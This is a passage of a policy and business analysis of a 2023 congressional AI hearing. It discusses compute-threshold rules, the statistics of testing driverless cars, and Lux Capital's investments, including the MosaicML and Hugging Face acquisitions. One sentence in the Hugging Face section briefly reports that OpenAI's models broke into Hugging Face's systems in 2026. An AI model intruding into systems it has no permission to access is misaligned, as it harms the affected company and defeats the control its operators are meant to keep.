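Murdick was open to licensing, but first wanted to know which agency would run it, how the government would pay for it and how to keep large companies from capturing the regulator. He also suggested changing the user agreements that free software companies from responsibility when their products fail.

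Matheny's reporting thresholds amount to registration. His mandatory tests would be closer to licensing if someone could stop a company from releasing a model that did badly on them, but he did not say whether anyone could.

### What happened to the 10²⁶ threshold

Matheny's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for training runs was aimed at models that developers had yet to build, and it was unlikely to affect most startups. Training MPT-30B took 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/500 of the threshold. At the speed and price that MosaicML quoted for Nvidia's H100 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost around $400 million, four times what Farshchi said the leading companies were spending.

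His parameter threshold was much stricter. Even GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Bloom had about the same number. Delangue had cited Bloom to the committee as an example of how openness makes AI safer.

President Joe Biden adopted the figure of 10²⁶ in his executive order of 30 October 2023, four months after the hearing. The order required developers to report training runs above that threshold, along with the results of their red-team tests, and set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Politico reported that December that RAND had helped to draft the order. The order followed the registration model, since developers did not need permission. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not completed it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

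State laws still use the number. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure.

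Trump has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and asked his advisers to draft a single national framework for Congress. In July 2026 Van Epps, a Tennessee Republican on the House Science Committee, still described the resulting framework as direction on how Congress should act.

A compute threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of a training run and only indirectly how dangerous the resulting model is. Distillation makes compute an even weaker indicator of danger, because a developer may need much less of it to copy a larger model's abilities than to develop them from scratch.

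### Farshchi on rules, and his test for driverless cars

Farshchi said very little about general rules for AI, and his clearest statement was a warning about secrecy. He expected some leading companies to withhold information to protect their advantage, and advised Congress to "question attempts to justify a lack of transparency with concerns about competition and safety". This put him nearer to Delangue than to Matheny, who saw safety as a reason to delay publishing some models. Farshchi did not say how Congress should tell a real safety concern from an excuse.

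He mentioned the exchange about licensing and registration only in passing, as an example of the "wild west" that had led him to ask for government training data. He took no position on whether developers should have to register or get a licence.

He was more specific about driverless cars, a field he had invested in. Eric Sorensen, an Illinois Democrat, asked how to ensure that autonomous school buses were safe. Farshchi wanted to wait until the technology had matured and engineers knew how it failed, and then require the vehicles to pass an audit, as cars already must pass crash tests. If human error caused an accident every 100,000 miles, he said, a driverless vehicle should have to be proven safe for at least that distance. Lux had a stake in Applied Intuition, which sells software for testing such vehicles.

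The principle is reasonable, but 100,000 miles is too short a distance. Suppose a car crashes as often as a human driver, at random and once per 100,000 miles on average. Its chance of completing a given distance without crashing is *e*^(−distance/100,000), where *e* is about 2.718. For 100,000 miles that is *e*⁻¹, so 37 per cent of cars no better than human drivers would pass Farshchi's test, as would 14 per cent of cars that crashed twice as often.

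To be 95 per cent confident that a car is better than a human driver, an auditor needs a test distance over which a car only as good as a human would have a 95 per cent chance of crashing at least once. That distance is 100,000 miles multiplied by the natural logarithm of 20, or about 300,000 miles. The test would still reject many good cars, because one that crashed half as often as a person would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one crash. A fairer audit would run longer and allow a few crashes.

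A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour could cover 300,000 miles in five days. Deaths are much harder to test for because they are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked this out in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for RAND, the organisation Matheny would later lead. Americans suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe. The same 100 cars, driving day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

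Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone and would need other methods. Their result supports Farshchi's comparison with crash tests more than his mileage rule, since a crash test examines a known danger directly instead of waiting for it to occur on the road. It also gives him a good reason to wait for the technology to settle down, because while developers are still changing the software every few weeks, much of the mileage they have collected comes from versions no longer in use.

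## Lux's AI investments and public positions since the hearing

Speaking at the hearing, Farshchi praised the Lux companies Hugging Face, MosaicML and Runway. Two of the three have since agreed to be acquired by larger companies. In writing, he also named Anduril, Applied Intuition and Fiddler.

### MosaicML's sale to Databricks

Naveen Rao co-founded MosaicML in 2021. Farshchi had also backed Rao's earlier chip company, Nervana. MosaicML sold software that let a company train a language model on its own data and keep control of the model. Its customers included the coding company Replit and the Allen Institute for AI. Lux, DCVC, Playground Global and other investors put in $64 million, according to *Databricks says it's buying MosaicML in a bid to 'democratize A.I.'* (Beltran, 2023).

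On 26 June 2023, four days after the hearing, Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, announced that it would buy MosaicML for about $1.3 billion. The price was about 20 times what investors had put in, and equal to $21 million for each of MosaicML's 62 employees. Shareholders' share was less than the full price, because the total given by Databricks (2023) included retention packages for staff.

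Databricks paid in its own shares, so the sale brought Lux no cash at the time. A venture capitalist familiar with the deal told Beltran that the investors would probably have to wait for cash until Databricks went public or was acquired. The earliest investors could then expect a "significant double-digit" return.

The hearing did not prompt MosaicML's sale to Databricks. Ali Ghodsi, Databricks' chief executive, said the two companies had been partners for about a year and that Databricks had begun considering a purchase a few months earlier. Farshchi told the committee that Lux had invested in MosaicML but did not mention a sale. Companies usually keep a merger confidential until they have signed it.

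The sale makes MosaicML a weaker example of what Farshchi wanted. He had presented it as a startup that could challenge OpenAI, but it gave up its independence two years after its founding. Money was probably a factor. MosaicML had raised less in total than the $100 million that Farshchi said it cost to train one leading model, while Databricks had raised $3.6 billion. The sale fits his argument about barriers to entry better than his optimism about the company.

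Still, the buyer, Databricks, was not one of the three cloud providers he had warned about. It had grown from a startup, and investors valued it at $38 billion in 2021. The deal gave Microsoft and Google a bigger competitor in AI software, although Databricks runs its products on their clouds and Amazon's. By 2025 it also offered customers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of companies MosaicML had set out to challenge.

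### Hugging Face's sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face stayed independent for longer. Later in 2023, the software company Salesforce led a funding round of roughly $200 million that more than doubled Hugging Face's share price, according to Victor and Efrati in *Salesforce Leads Financing of AI Startup at More Than $4 Billion Valuation*. Nvidia took part, as did its competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm.

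In 2025 Hugging Face reportedly refused another $500 million from Nvidia because the investment would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder (Nusca, 2026, *It's official*). Delangue explained the decision to sell the whole company a year later by saying, "This summer, the planets aligned" (Nusca, 2026). OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face that summer, and the company reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible (Fortune, 2026).

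The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* (2026) calculated that the price of $12.93 billion is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million. That is expensive, but Salesforce paid more than 100 times revenue at the 2023 valuation of $4.5 billion, which implies revenue below $45 million at the time. Sales therefore more than tripled in three years, which accounts for the entire rise in price.

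Hugging Face's shareholders will receive about $11.9 billion, and employees who stay will receive up to $1 billion more in shares, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Lux has not published the size of its stake, but each one per cent of the company would be worth about $119 million. The shares Lux bought in the round it led more than doubled in value in 2023, and the sale values the company at 2.6 times its 2023 level. If Hugging Face has issued few new shares since then, Lux's shares from that round would be worth at least five times what it paid.

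Nvidia has a commercial reason to want open models to succeed. Its large customers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are designing their own chips, and Nusca reports that Nvidia sees open models as a future source of revenue. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push into the software and tools that AI developers use.

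The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Hugging Face is meant to remain independent and not favour Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. That promise matters to AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. They will receive part of the purchase price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026), but will then depend on a competitor to distribute models that run on their chips. In early December 2026, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

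Farshchi identified the companies that rent out compute as the bottleneck. He did not mention Nvidia in either of his 2023 statements, although it supplied most of those companies' AI hardware and MosaicML trained its models on Nvidia's chips. The sale also puts Lux in an awkward position, because Farshchi had asked Congress to protect competition in AI and Lux now stands to make a great deal of money from a deal that competition authorities are examining.

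### Lux's other AI companies

Runway, the video company, raised $308 million in April 2025. That June, investors valued Applied Intuition, which makes vehicle-testing software, at $15 billion. Fiddler, a much smaller business than the other two, sells tools that monitor AI applications for bias, errors and gradual changes in behaviour.

Lux Capital now lists several more AI companies on Farshchi's profile and counts itself among their first investors. They pursue quite different ideas:

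- Together AI rents out compute for training and running open models. Lux led its first funding round, of $20 million, in May 2023.
- Sakana AI, a Tokyo laboratory whose founders include one of the inventors of the transformer, set out to build smaller models. It raised $30 million in January 2024, in a round that Lux led.
- Physical Intelligence develops AI to control robots. Lux, Thrive Capital and Jeff Bezos led its $400 million round in November 2024.
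- Cognition makes an AI agent that writes software. Founders Fund, another venture firm, led its $400 million round in September 2025, which valued it at $10.2 billion.

Farshchi himself has recently returned to investing in chips. Cognichip is developing AI to help engineers design them, and Lux and Mayfield jointly led its $33 million first round in May 2025. Majestic Labs designs servers with far more memory than ordinary ones, so that a large model needs fewer machines. It had raised more than $100 million by November 2025; Lux led its first round and Bow Wave Capital its second. With both companies, Farshchi is repeating the bet he made on Nervana, that better hardware can make AI much cheaper. If either company succeeds, it will lower the barrier he described in his testimony, without help from Congress.

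Lux's $1.5 billion ninth fund would have paid for only one or two of the training runs that Anthropic's chief executive described in 2024. A firm of Lux's size can help start a company that builds leading models, but it cannot cover the cost of keeping that company competitive.

### The forecast about defence

Lucas asked Farshchi how civilian AI research would affect defence over the next few years. Farshchi expected more private money to go into companies that sell to the US government, and said these companies would build on open-source technology instead of reinventing it. He gave Palantir and SpaceX as examples of government suppliers that had made their investors rich.

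Anduril's growth supports the first half of that forecast. The company was founded in 2017 to supply software-based technology to the American military and its allies, its chief executive told Congress (Schimpf, 2023, *Statement of Brian Schimpf*). Its software combines data from many sensors into a single picture of a battlefield. Investors valued it at about $8.5 billion in December 2022 and at $30.5 billion in June 2025, when it raised $2.5 billion. AlleyWatch's *The 19 Largest Global Startup Funding Rounds of July 2026* (2026) includes funding for autonomous defence drones, and every round listed was worth at least $300 million.

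Companies that began with civilian products have also moved into defence. In his written statement, Farshchi described Applied Intuition as a supplier to makers of autonomous vehicles. A month later, his colleague Josh Wolfe told Congress that it also supplied the Department of Defense. The company now has a separate defence business, Applied Intuition Defense, and one of its founders has testified to the House Armed Services Committee about military purchasing.

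Farshchi's forecast was fairly safe, since he was predicting that an existing trend would continue, and Lux had already invested on that basis. The war in Ukraine, which Lucas had mentioned in his opening statement, gave investors another reason to expect demand. Funding totals do not show what companies built their products from, so it is harder to tell whether open-source technology helped.

More investment does not guarantee more sales, either. Wolfe complained to Congress that defence entrepreneurs faced short-lived funding programmes whose leaders and reporting lines kept changing. That week's Lux newsletter recommended an article arguing that very few new technologies ever win a long-term military contract. If that is still true, much of the new money will go to companies that never win large government orders.

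### Who stood to gain from the recommendations

Lux's interest in the hearing went beyond Hugging Face. Most of what Farshchi asked for would have helped at least one company in which the firm had invested:

| Farshchi's request | Lux companies that could gain | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute, some of it for startups | MosaicML, Runway | Cheaper training |
| Help for competitors of the three cloud providers | Together AI | Support for its main business |
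| Government data for training models | MosaicML, Runway, Hugging Face | Less legal risk, and more data to host |
| Scrutiny of companies that withhold information | Hugging Face, Fiddler | More demand for open models and monitoring tools |
| Larger grants for leading researchers | Companies that Lux starts or funds early | More inventions and potential founders |

Together AI had perhaps the most direct interest, since it was trying to compete with the cloud providers. Farshchi did not mention it in either statement, though Lux's investment was public. The benefit to MosaicML was less certain, because free public compute might have taken some customers who rented chips from it. His requests did not cover military purchasing, so they had no obvious benefit for Anduril.

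The link between two of the five witnesses mattered most when Foushee asked Farshchi and Delangue what smaller companies needed. Only they answered. Delangue said that startups needed data and access to AI systems as well as compute, and Farshchi agreed. The committee therefore heard about small companies' needs from an investor and the head of a company he had a stake in, but from nobody at a startup outside Lux's portfolio.

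But neither man hid the connection. Lucas had already announced it, and Farshchi began his remarks by listing Hugging Face among Lux's companies and pointing out that its founder was on the panel. In its quarterly report to investors, *Lux Q2 2023 Report* (2023), Lux called Hugging Face a "Lux-family company" and was plainly pleased that they had testified together.

People with no stake in Lux's companies, including Lofgren and the federal task force, also wanted wider access to compute. Their support is better evidence for NAIRR than Farshchi's. His financial interest calls for more caution about the requests he was the main advocate for, particularly the incentives for competing cloud companies. An investor could easily mistake what helps a portfolio for what helps the country. Farshchi gave the committee no estimate of what those incentives would cost or how many startups they would help.

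### What Farshchi and Lux have said since

Wolfe, who co-founded Lux, testified to the House select committee on China on 26 July 2023, five weeks after Farshchi's appearance. *Commanding Heights* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023) lists the other witnesses as a former head of US counterintelligence and a researcher from the German Marshall Fund. Wolfe asked for stable long-term research funding, more visas for exceptional scientists and entrepreneurs, and stronger defences against Chinese interference in American universities and companies.

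Wolfe agreed with Farshchi that private investors depend on public science, and said none of Lux's companies would exist without decades of earlier research. But while Farshchi thought the National Science Foundation spread its money among too many people, Wolfe thought biologists had to compete too hard for a limited supply of grants, and that deadlines and paperwork kept scientists from difficult questions. Giving more to a few leading researchers would make that competition worse for everyone else, unless Congress also increased total funding.

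Farshchi also expected more from government than Wolfe did. He wanted public AI computers, while Wolfe, in the remarks reprinted in Lux Capital's *Never Again*, said that individual pioneers could take the country further than any centralised plan, and credited American success to "unfettered markets" and fair competition. The two positions are compatible if the government pays for research and compute and leaves the choice of products to companies, but neither man said how he would divide those roles.

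Wolfe was much more forceful than Farshchi about China. He said Lux had never funded startups in countries hostile to the United States and never would. He asked the committee to imagine an Alzheimer's cure that had been tested on a million Uyghurs, the Muslim minority whom China has detained in large numbers. He wanted American science to compete well enough that nobody would have to choose whether to use such a cure.

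In 2025, after the Trump administration cut federal research grants, Lux offered support to American scientists who had lost funding. The offer was consistent with what both partners had told Congress, and it gave the firm an early look at research it might want to turn into companies. A venture firm can save some projects this way, but its investors expect a return, so it is a poor substitute for grants that fund work with no foreseeable product.

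By June 2026 Wolfe was less impressed by the strength of the largest technology companies than Farshchi had been. In *Lux Capital cofounder Josh Wolfe's limited-odds, high-stakes 2027 predictions* (Garfinkle, 2026), he said they were more fragile than they looked because index funds buy their shares automatically. He said a fall of 10 to 15 per cent in the Nasdaq, concentrated in those companies, could cause a crisis, though he considered this unlikely. He was talking about share prices, which can fall a long way without reducing a company's control over computing power.

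Farshchi does not appear to have taken a public position on any AI bill since the hearing. Wolfe did not propose rules for AI models in his testimony.
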